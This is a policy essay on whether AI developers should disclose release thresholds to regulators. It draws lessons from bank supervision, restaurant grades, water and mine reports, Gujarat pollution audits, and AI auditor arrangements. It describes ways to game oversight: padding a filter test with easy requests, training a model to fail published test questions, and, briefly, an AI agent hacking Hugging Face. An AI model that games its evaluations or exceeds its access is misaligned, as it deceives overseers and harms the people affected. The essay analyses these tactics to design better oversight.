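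The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as bolder bankers who might both hold less capital and see less danger. They also found that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged. If the bankers had believed their low estimates, their interest rates should have reflected them. However, some of the banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements. These banks may have been preparing for the end of the trial, or part of the pattern may have another cause.

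Banks' risk estimates can differ without any bank cheating. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks disagreed widely about the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, found that loans on which banks disagreed more, partly because their models differed, carried higher interest rates even after accounting for the known risks. Lenders apparently treated the disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty. The gap between Harrow's cut-off and Lowell's might likewise reflect uncertainty rather than carelessness.

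Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, looked at trading instead of lending. Banks report a "value-at-risk", a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. A bank that reports a lower figure needs less capital, but under the Basel rules its requirement goes up once losses exceed the figure five times in a year.

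When a bank's equity capital fell, its figures failed substantially more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed reliable reports. Volatile markets can cause extra failures even at a bank that reports honestly, but they don't easily explain why the banks with the most to gain from misreporting had more of them.

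Regulators responded to evidence of this kind by limiting how much a bank's models can lower its capital requirements. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed that models shouldn't reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard approach. An AI regulator would find this limit harder to copy, since AI has no standard approach on which to base a floor.

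### Evidence that supervision makes banks safer

These studies show that supervisors missed a good deal, but not that banks would have behaved as well without them. Two other studies suggest that banks would have behaved worse.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Fed supervisors spent their time. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each one get more attention than their size and riskiness would explain. A bank that is among the five largest in one district might rank far lower in New York. The researchers compared top-five banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The top-five banks had less risky loans, less volatile results and smaller losses in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or earn less. The matched banks may still differ in other ways, though a bank's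 rank depends partly on the size of the other banks in its district, which it doesn't control.

The second study has a cleaner design. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff left rather than move, and the number of examinations fell by about a third in the following year. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares the associations in those states with others that had kept their examiners. Those that lost examiners took much more risk and were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the public more. Texas also had a severe property crash in the 1980s, which makes the comparison harder. But the associations' riskiness was not the reason for the office's move, so the loss of examiners is a plausible cause of the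 difference.

Both studies measure supervision as a whole, in which examiners read files, ask questions and can order a bank to change. They therefore can't show how much of the benefit would remain if examiners could only read the files.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors read a great deal about the bank but acted too late. The bank served technology companies in California and put much of their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

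The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) came out seven weeks after the bank failed, along with examination documents that are normally confidential. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. In November 2021, examiners had sent the bank six findings about how it managed the risk of running short of cash. In 2022 they criticised its board and its risk management, and lowered its rating. They started preparing an enforcement agreement that August but hadn't delivered it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers.

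The bank also had an internal limit on how much it could lose from changes in interest rates, which it had broken on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it changed its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank still owned the same bonds. Examiners didn't issue a finding on its interest-rate modelling until that November.

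Harrow could do much the same by changing how it counts refusals until its model falls below the cut-off. Letting regulators see such a change isn't enough, since Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could see the bank's models and still took seven months to object.

In his review, Barr partly blamed policies from the years before the failure, which had pushed supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. That is another reason to give an AI regulator a deadline for its reply. This one failure shows that an official can have complete access, a correct diagnosis and legal powers, and still not act in time. It can't show how often supervisors succeed, since a bank that fixes its problems in private rarely gets a public review.

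### Whether the regulator's own test should be secret

Each year, the Fed uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result of this stress test helps set each bank's capital requirement. For years the Fed published only a general description of the models, and banks complained that they couldn't calculate their requirements and so couldn't plan for them.

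Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, set out the trade-off mathematically. Suppose the regulator's model underestimates the losses on one type of loan. Banks will make too many of those loans if they can see the model, but if they can't, they may avoid sound loans for fear that the test will treat those loans harshly. The regulator can reduce the second problem by keeping the test secret and making it easier to pass. But revealing part of the model can be better, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital wouldn't do much damage. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure any of these factors.

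Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024 over the secrecy of its stress-test models. In a May 2025 court filing, the Fed agreed to disclose the models in full, according to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*. That October, it asked for comments on the models, the framework for designing the hypothetical recessions, and the recession it planned to use in 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025).

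Barr, by then an ordinary governor, opposed the plan. He had warned in a speech that banks could "game the results" and get lower capital requirements without reducing their risks, according to Orrick (2025). He proposed instead to stop using the test to set capital, so that the Board could keep it secret and change it freely. When the Board voted on the proposal, Barr (2025) predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the test would become an "ossified exercise" that gave "illusory comfort" about the banks.

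In February 2026, the Fed kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objecting that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The decision partly supports him because it is the kind of delay he had predicted, though a one-year delay during a change of system doesn't prove lasting stagnation.

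The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). 鲍's report for a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, gives the fullest account of the vote. The Fed will invite comments every year on the recession scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Bowman argued that the test would stay robust, and the industry groups welcomed the rules. Barr, who cast the vote against, thought they would weaken both the test and the banks. It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models.

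The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for banks. To game a stress test, a bank has to rearrange billions of dollars of loans, whereas Harrow could train its model to fail 200 published questions. Secrecy would also burden developers less under a law that only required disclosure, because with no test to pass, they would have no reason to hold back a useful model for fear of failing.

A regulator could reasonably publish which abilities worry it and what level of skill it considers dangerous, while keeping the test questions secret. It should also avoid a timetable like the Fed's, because a biology test could become too easy while the regulator was still reviewing comments. Under the proposal that Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarise, the Fed would publish its scenarios for comment by October 15 and settle them by the following February 15. It would also have to respond to comments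 on material changes to its models before implementing those changes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Examiners work at the largest US banks year-round, and some have desks there. They learn who wins arguments and which reports managers ignore. The AI Office's small safety team mostly reads what the companies send. If developers had to submit their release thresholds, the team would receive Harrow's decision memo, but it would still have missed the two years of meetings where it could have learned whether the safety committee usually loses.

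Banks also measure risk in common terms. A default means nearly the same thing at every bank, and losses are measured in money, so Plosser and Santos could compare two banks' estimates for the same loan. Cut-offs on different biology tests can't be compared this way. The nearest equivalent would be for a regulator to ask Harrow and Lowell to apply their full criteria to the same freely available model. If Harrow concluded that the model needed special safeguards and Lowell didn't, the regulator would know that the difference came from their standards.

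The most serious difference is that bank supervisors can check forecasts against a record of outcomes. Companies default every year, and the Basel rules require at least five years of data behind a bank's estimates of default. Behn and colleagues could show that the German estimates were too low only because they could count the defaults. Nobody can check AI developers' forecasts of catastrophe this way, because there is no comparable record of catastrophes that followed from release decisions.

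Testing produces plenty of data on some parts of a release threshold. Harrow can test its filters on 10,000 requests, and an official can run another 10,000 to check the reported 98.7 percent. But no record of past cases shows whether 98.7 percent is safe enough, or whether a model that answers 60 percent of the questions could help someone grow a pathogen. On those points, an AI regulator would be judging the developer's reasoning with much less past experience to draw on than a bank examiner has.

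## Whether disclosure changes the standards companies set

Disclosure laws have probably made drinking water cleaner and mines safer in the United States. But those laws required the publication of records that regulators already held, so their effects are weak evidence of what happens when a company shows its standard to an official in confidence. The best experiment on reporting to a regulator found widespread false readings. AI developers have weakened their public safety commitments more often than they have strengthened them, though nobody can yet tell how much the new laws influenced this.

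### Four possible effects

Suppose Harrow's chief executive overrules the safety committee and releases a model that scored 98.7 percent, below the pass mark of 99. Just afterward, a new law requires Harrow to send its whole release threshold to a regulator.

The law could raise Harrow's standard. The chief executive may hesitate to overrule the committee again if an official will read her reasons and compare them with Lowell's. Preparing the file could also reveal a problem, such as three exceptions in a row that nobody at Harrow had considered together.

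Disclosure could instead change only the wording of Harrow's criteria. Its lawyers would write a longer and more careful document, while the people who approve releases would make decisions as they did before. This is most likely if the official reads the document but never sees the decisions.

Disclosure could also lead companies to set lower or vaguer standards. If Harrow faces awkward questions or a fine for missing its pass mark, its easiest remedy is to lower the mark to 98 percent or replace the number with the word "robust".

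And the law could do nothing, because the official never opens the file or because Harrow was already as careful as the official wanted.

| Effect | Harrow's written standard | Harrow's next decision at 98.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rises | May stay the same | Waits until the filters reach 99 percent |
| Only the wording changes | Longer or more precise | Releases by overruling the committee |
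| Standard becomes lower or vaguer | Falls to 98 percent, or loses its number | Releases without needing an exception |
| Nothing | Stays the same | Releases by overruling the committee |

To tell whether a company has raised its standard, an official needs to see both its written release criteria and its release decision. Better results on the next model wouldn't be enough, because filters might have become cheaper or the test easier. A cleaner check is to apply last year's criteria and this year's to the same old model. If the model passes last year's criteria but fails this year's, the standard has risen.

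The official should also look for clusters of results that barely pass. A company can produce such a cluster honestly, by improving its product only until it passes. But it can also produce one by adjusting the measurement, so a cluster is a good reason to repeat the test independently.

### Publishing what regulators already knew

#### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing each restaurant a hygiene grade card after its inspection, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the cards gave new information to customers but not to the regulator.

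In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards. The cards gave owners a financial reason to improve hygiene. Before they were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5.7 percent more than before, while those with a B earned only 0.7 percent more.

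But inspectors might also have become more lenient once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. In July 1997, before the cards were introduced, the county had also changed its scoring method, which raised the average score by about 8 points, presumably without making kitchens cleaner. Jin and Leslie adjusted for that change. To check whether lenient inspectors explained the remaining rise, they used hospital records and found that the cards reduced admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent.

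This finding became one of the most influential in research on disclosure, but it was probably wrong. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. The original method detected the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which had introduced grades. When Ho and colleagues corrected the statistical model, the effect disappeared.

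Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found that illness in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested the benefits might have spilled over into nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether grades in one county could have cut illness by 20 percent across the whole region at once. That seems unlikely, and the earlier tests by Ho and colleagues had found no significant sign of spillovers.

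Ho's team didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the cards may well have improved hygiene. But without the hospital figures, it is much harder to rule out the possibility that inspectors graded generously. An AI regulator would face the same doubt if it judged a disclosure law by developers' own test scores.

#### Drinking-water reports

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report until regulators let them post it online and mail a notice instead. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail reports cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent, from about one every two years to roughly one every three. Bennear and Olmstead report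 in their summary of the study that more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

A national study had a similar result. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched suppliers that faced each publication rule with similar suppliers that didn't, and estimated that disclosure reduced violations by about 33 percent, an effect that lasted at least four years. They found no evidence that suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can leave harmful by-products.

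The researchers changed their minds about the cause, which matters for AI. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure as the explanation, since customers can't easily switch to another water supplier but can complain. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to measure violations and report them to the state. But the national study found no difference between suppliers with richer and poorer customers, or between places with different politics. Baker and colleagues concluded that measuring and reporting had probably led suppliers to improve their own processes.

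If that is right, a confidential file might do nearly as much good as a public one, because Harrow would learn from writing it regardless of who read it. But preparing a report can't easily explain why suppliers with stricter publication rules improved more, since even the smallest suppliers, which only had to provide a report on request, had to prepare one.

#### Mine-safety records

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded partly by requiring companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list their mines' safety violations in those reports. The government had been publishing the same violations on a website for a decade, but few people visited it.

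Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by the 151 companies subject to the disclosure rule with mines whose owners don't file financial reports. In the affected mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. The safety improvements came with lower hourly output per worker in the affected coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue.

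Christensen and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the disaster itself, which could have frightened large companies more than small ones. They looked at an earlier mining law, which Congress passed in 2006 after similar accidents and applied to every mine. The two groups of mines had responded to that law in the same way, which makes the explanation less likely. The researchers think investors were part of the reason for the improvement. When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its shares fell by 0.41 percent on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings.

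#### What this means for confidential disclosure

In all three cases, officials had the information before the law changed, and the improvement came when customers, voters or investors could see it too. That is awkward for supporters of confidential disclosure, because restaurants and mines had reported to a regulator or been inspected by one for years, and publication still made a difference. But the studies can't show that the regulators' knowledge had achieved nothing, because none of them compared it with a situation where officials knew nothing.

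Another important difference is that these laws revealed how well companies met standards that the government had written. A mine owner couldn't rewrite the safety rules to get fewer violations on its record, but Harrow can rewrite its threshold.

### Reporting to a regulator

The Indian state of Gujarat makes its more polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Before the experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

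The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 73 percent of factories between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. When engineers measured the same chimneys, only 19 percent were in that range. The auditors reported 7 percent of factories above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers would have found the cluster too.

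The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors in the reformed group still reported 39 percent of factories as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' readings. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that confidential reporting can change what companies do, because factories were assigned at random and the researchers measured actual pollution. But it compared honest reporting with dishonest reporting, rather than with no reporting at all. The regulator could also punish factories, and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. The worst polluters faced the heaviest penalties, which probably explains why they improved most. Harrow would have much less to fear from a law that let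 an official read its file but not delay its model.

Companies can also distort a reported result without falsifying anything. *Sampling out*, a study by Bennear and colleagues of more than 500 water systems in Massachusetts, found that some avoided violations by taking more samples than the rules required. For larger systems, a violation depended on the percentage of samples containing bacteria. If 3 of 50 samples contain bacteria, the rate is 6 percent, above the 5 percent limit. If the system then takes 15 more samples and all are clean, the rate falls to 4.6 percent and the system passes, though its water is no cleaner.

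Harrow could reach its 99 percent pass mark without changing its filters, by making the test easier. The filters let through 130 of 10,000 harmful requests, so they stopped 98.7 percent. If Harrow added 3,000 harmful requests that are easy to catch and the filters stopped them all, they would have let through 130 of 13,000, or 1 percent. Harrow would then pass, and every number in its file would be true.

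The German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk did so mainly when the estimates affected how much capital they needed. A regulator therefore has to choose its consequences carefully. Companies may ignore a regulator that imposes none, as many Gujarat factories might have done, but they will find ways to manipulate a number if heavy consequences depend on it alone. Repeating some of the measurements, as the engineers did, seems the most reliable defence.

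### How AI safety frameworks have changed

The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. If these measures had raised developers' standards, the safety frameworks developers publish would probably show at least some sign of it.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, before either text was final, and OpenAI had not replaced it when it announced a rewrite in August 2026. The framework already included the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements after a rival's release. So the final texts can't have caused that loosening, although experts were drafting the Code at the time and OpenAI could have anticipated the result.

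OpenAI's practice may have changed more than its framework. If the new safety requirements that its spokesperson mentioned in November 2026 are strict, OpenAI has raised the threshold it applies in practice without changing the one it publishes, and a study of public documents would not show this change.

The best candidate for a threshold that the Code encouraged is the one for harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's framework. The company announced version 3.0, which includes it, on September 22, 2025, according to the reference list in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). The Code requires every signatory to cover manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed it, but none of their frameworks listed manipulation as a covered risk when METR compared them that December.

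Those three companies may be following the Code by covering manipulation in a separate document for the AI Office, which the public can't read. Still, if the Code had been the main reason for Google's threshold, it should have had a similar effect on the other public frameworks. Google may have been more worried about manipulation.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic made larger changes. Its policy was still at version 2.2 in December 2025 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The older weapons threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and the newer one keeps the phrase "significantly help". The newer threshold is somewhat narrower because it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

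The versions differ more in what Anthropic promises to do when a model crosses the threshold. Version 2.2 required safeguards "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", and METR found that it also set conditions for halting a model's release and its development. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, because it won't commit unilaterally to the higher standard it recommends for the whole industry.

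In the terms of the Harrow example, the capability threshold barely changed, but the commitment attached to it weakened. Other parts of the policy are demanding, including the regular Risk Reports, some of which require outside review. The same document can make a company more open about its standard and less strictly bound by it, so greater transparency isn't evidence of greater safety.

#### The overall direction

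The most systematic evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from twelve developers. It traced 710 commitments and recorded whether each became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved or stayed the same. Of the changes, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment.

Developers often didn't mention these changes. Zhu compared each revision with the developer's own account of it, such as a changelog or blog post, and classed 64 percent of the important changes as "silent" because the developer hadn't clearly identified them. The figure was 30 percent when Zhu counted only changes whose subject the developer hadn't mentioned at all. Under the stricter definition, 70 percent of weakening changes were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthening ones.

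The 75 percent figure should be treated with some caution. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another way, and gave minor procedural promises the same weight as promises not to release a dangerous model. A Claude model did the first round of coding, which included the policies of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no other person coded the entries independently. Even so, different judgements about a few dozen entries probably wouldn't reverse such a lopsided result.

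Companies differ greatly in how easy changes to their standards are to follow. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision since version 2.2, so readers can find each altered word. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Across the industry, Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a different text under the same version label or at the same address. *The Conscience Fallacy* lists the October 2026 version of Meta's document as the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*, formerly the *Frontier AI Framework*. A reader would have to compare the two texts to know whether any threshold had changed.

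SB 53 seems to have changed how Anthropic reports its revisions. In its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu notes that this follows the statute almost word for word. Shared wording is much better evidence that the law caused the change than timing alone. But the effect is on how Anthropic announces changes, not on how strict its standard is. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them.

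SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list every commitment they altered. Zhu argues that a list would be more useful, since a company can justify a revision in general terms without revealing which commitments it dropped. Requiring a list is a sensible reform that would take little effort. Signatories to the Code already have to send the AI Office every update to their unredacted frameworks, so its staff could compare the versions themselves.

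The Foundation Model Transparency Index has found that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined, according to Zhu. The Index scores companies on whether they disclose given types of information, so a company with very lax standards could score well by describing them fully.

### Whether developers keep to their frameworks

A stricter framework makes no difference if the company ignores it, and there is little research on whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because the frameworks were so new and partly because public information was scarce and there were no standard external audits.

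Most studies instead score the safety frameworks that companies publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent.

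Developers could evidently improve by copying one another, and an official who could compare their files might encourage them to. But a company could also quickly triple its score by copying its rivals' paragraphs. That would be a clear case of the second effect, because the company's document would improve while its decisions stayed the same.

Some evidence about compliance comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic, for example, admitted that its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the safety buffer its policy then required, which an outsider would struggle to discover. Anthropic later dropped the buffer as too hard to measure precisely. It may well have been right to do so, but the third effect would look the same from outside. An official with the underlying test records could judge whether the measurement was impossible or only inconvenient.

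California's law makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, so companies already have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Enforcement could strengthen that reason. If the state took a company to court for missing a 99 percent pass mark it had published, fewer companies would put numbers in their frameworks.

California can still influence the outcome through the level of detail it requires in companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists this among the choices the state has to make early. If the state insists on measurable commitments, companies will find it harder to protect themselves by being vague, but they could still choose commitments that are easy to meet. Regulators also lack a good way to judge whether a commitment is too easy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to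 develop common thresholds for the industry. For biological risks, it identified what evidence was missing but could not produce a figure ready for use.

### Why timing doesn't prove cause

Illness fell in Los Angeles after the county introduced restaurant grade cards, and for 16 years researchers credited the cards. A comparison with nearby counties then showed that an outbreak had raised illness before the cards were introduced. Changes in AI companies' standards after disclosure could be misread in the same way, because several other events since 2025 may also have affected them.

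Models have become far more capable, so thresholds that once seemed remote are now a real burden. A company that could easily promise in 2023 to halt a dangerous release may find the promise very hard to keep in 2026. Competition has also grown, and both Anthropic and OpenAI cite their rivals' behaviour in explaining when they would do less or more. Evaluation methods have changed as well, and companies have sometimes dropped a test for the good reason that it no longer measured anything.

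When two events happen close together, it can also be hard to tell which one led a company to change its standards. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. The hack is the more obvious cause, but the new risk of fines gave OpenAI a second reason to review its safety rules.

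These other pressures could hide a law's benefits as easily as they could make a useless law look effective. Suppose competition would have pushed Harrow's pass mark from 99 percent to 97, but a disclosure law led its managers to settle on 98. An observer would see the standard fall after the law took effect and might blame the law, even though the pass mark would have fallen further without it. SB 53 and the Code may therefore have helped even though Zhu found that most changes weakened standards.

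The usual solution is a comparison group, as in the studies of mines and restaurants, but few AI developers could form one. Only seven developers in Zhu's collection have published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks, and European law applies to any developer that sells its models in Europe, wherever it is based. Companies too small for California's heavier duties are too different from OpenAI to be very useful for comparison.

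A regulator could learn more by studying changes within each company. It could apply the files Harrow submitted before and after a revision to the same model and see whether the decision changed. It could then read Harrow's internal reasons for the revision and check whether they mentioned the law, a competitor or a broken test. Harrow might make its reasons sound better than they were, but it would have difficulty disguising the two decisions. Nobody can run this check with public frameworks, because most of them omit the cut-offs and pass marks the decision depends on.

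## Alternatives to handing the threshold to a regulator

A third party could check a developer's release threshold, or a regulator could check it without keeping a copy. Private evaluators already have close access to some companies, but they work on the company's terms and don't have to tell officials what they find. The best substitute for a filing is probably to let officials read the threshold at the developer's offices, because the regulator would still learn the threshold but would have no copy for hackers to steal.

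### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

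The accord had no dates until the White House published them on December 3, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

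A company can hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. Because the company writes those standards itself, even a thorough audit might show only that it follows rules it has just written.

The auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino's account mentions no requirement that they report to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms in much the same way. Harrow could therefore show an auditor its entire threshold without any government official seeing it. Harrow could also leave the threshold out, since the four layers don't mention release criteria. The accord does acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

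This arrangement answers the objections about secrecy quite well. A private auditor's files are outside public-records law, and a company can pay for expertise that the AI Office struggles to hire. It does much less to build trust. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its safeguards, or agree a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

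In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported false readings on a large scale even with a legal limit to measure against. AI auditors have no such limit. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Even an honest and competent auditor may achieve little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants measurement standards, a mandatory duty to fix deficiencies, and a way to tell the relevant people outside the company when a model fails. The obvious way to tell them would be a report to the regulator. The accord's audits would then become a form of confidential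 disclosure, in which the auditor reads the evidence and sends its conclusions to the official.

### Evaluators and officials inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. They would have closer access than auditors, who usually make a short visit and see only what the client has agreed to show. Amodei also called on governments to require this access at other companies.

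Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive information.

These evaluators are well placed to learn the operative threshold because they can talk to employees and follow decisions as the company makes them, much as resident bank examiners do. But they may not be able to publish everything they learn. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is what the most nearly numerical threshold in the company's policy covers. METR could share its highest-level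 conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is much better than a silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement at exactly the points where experts might disagree.

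Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weak reason to withhold it from an official who is bound to secrecy and doesn't build AI models. The episode is therefore some of the best evidence that a confidential filing would add something to private evaluation, even when the company is unusually open with its evaluators.

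#### Independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. In Gyges' view, METR has too few staff and isn't independent in the way an accountant must be. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has.

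The criticism about social ties is fair but not decisive, since almost everyone who can evaluate these models knows people who build them. METR's openness about the November redactions also counts somewhat in its favor. The objection that developers can revoke an evaluator's access is harder to answer. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, and one that refuses may not get to evaluate the next model.

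Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic admits in the same document that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also thinks pooled or government funding would be better than its own (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The Gujarat reform, which paid auditors from a central fund, suggests Anthropic is right about funding.

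A law could fix some of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also lists embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. If the law guaranteed the evaluators' access, a company could no longer end it after an unwelcome report. But the regulator would still learn nothing unless the evaluators had to report to it.

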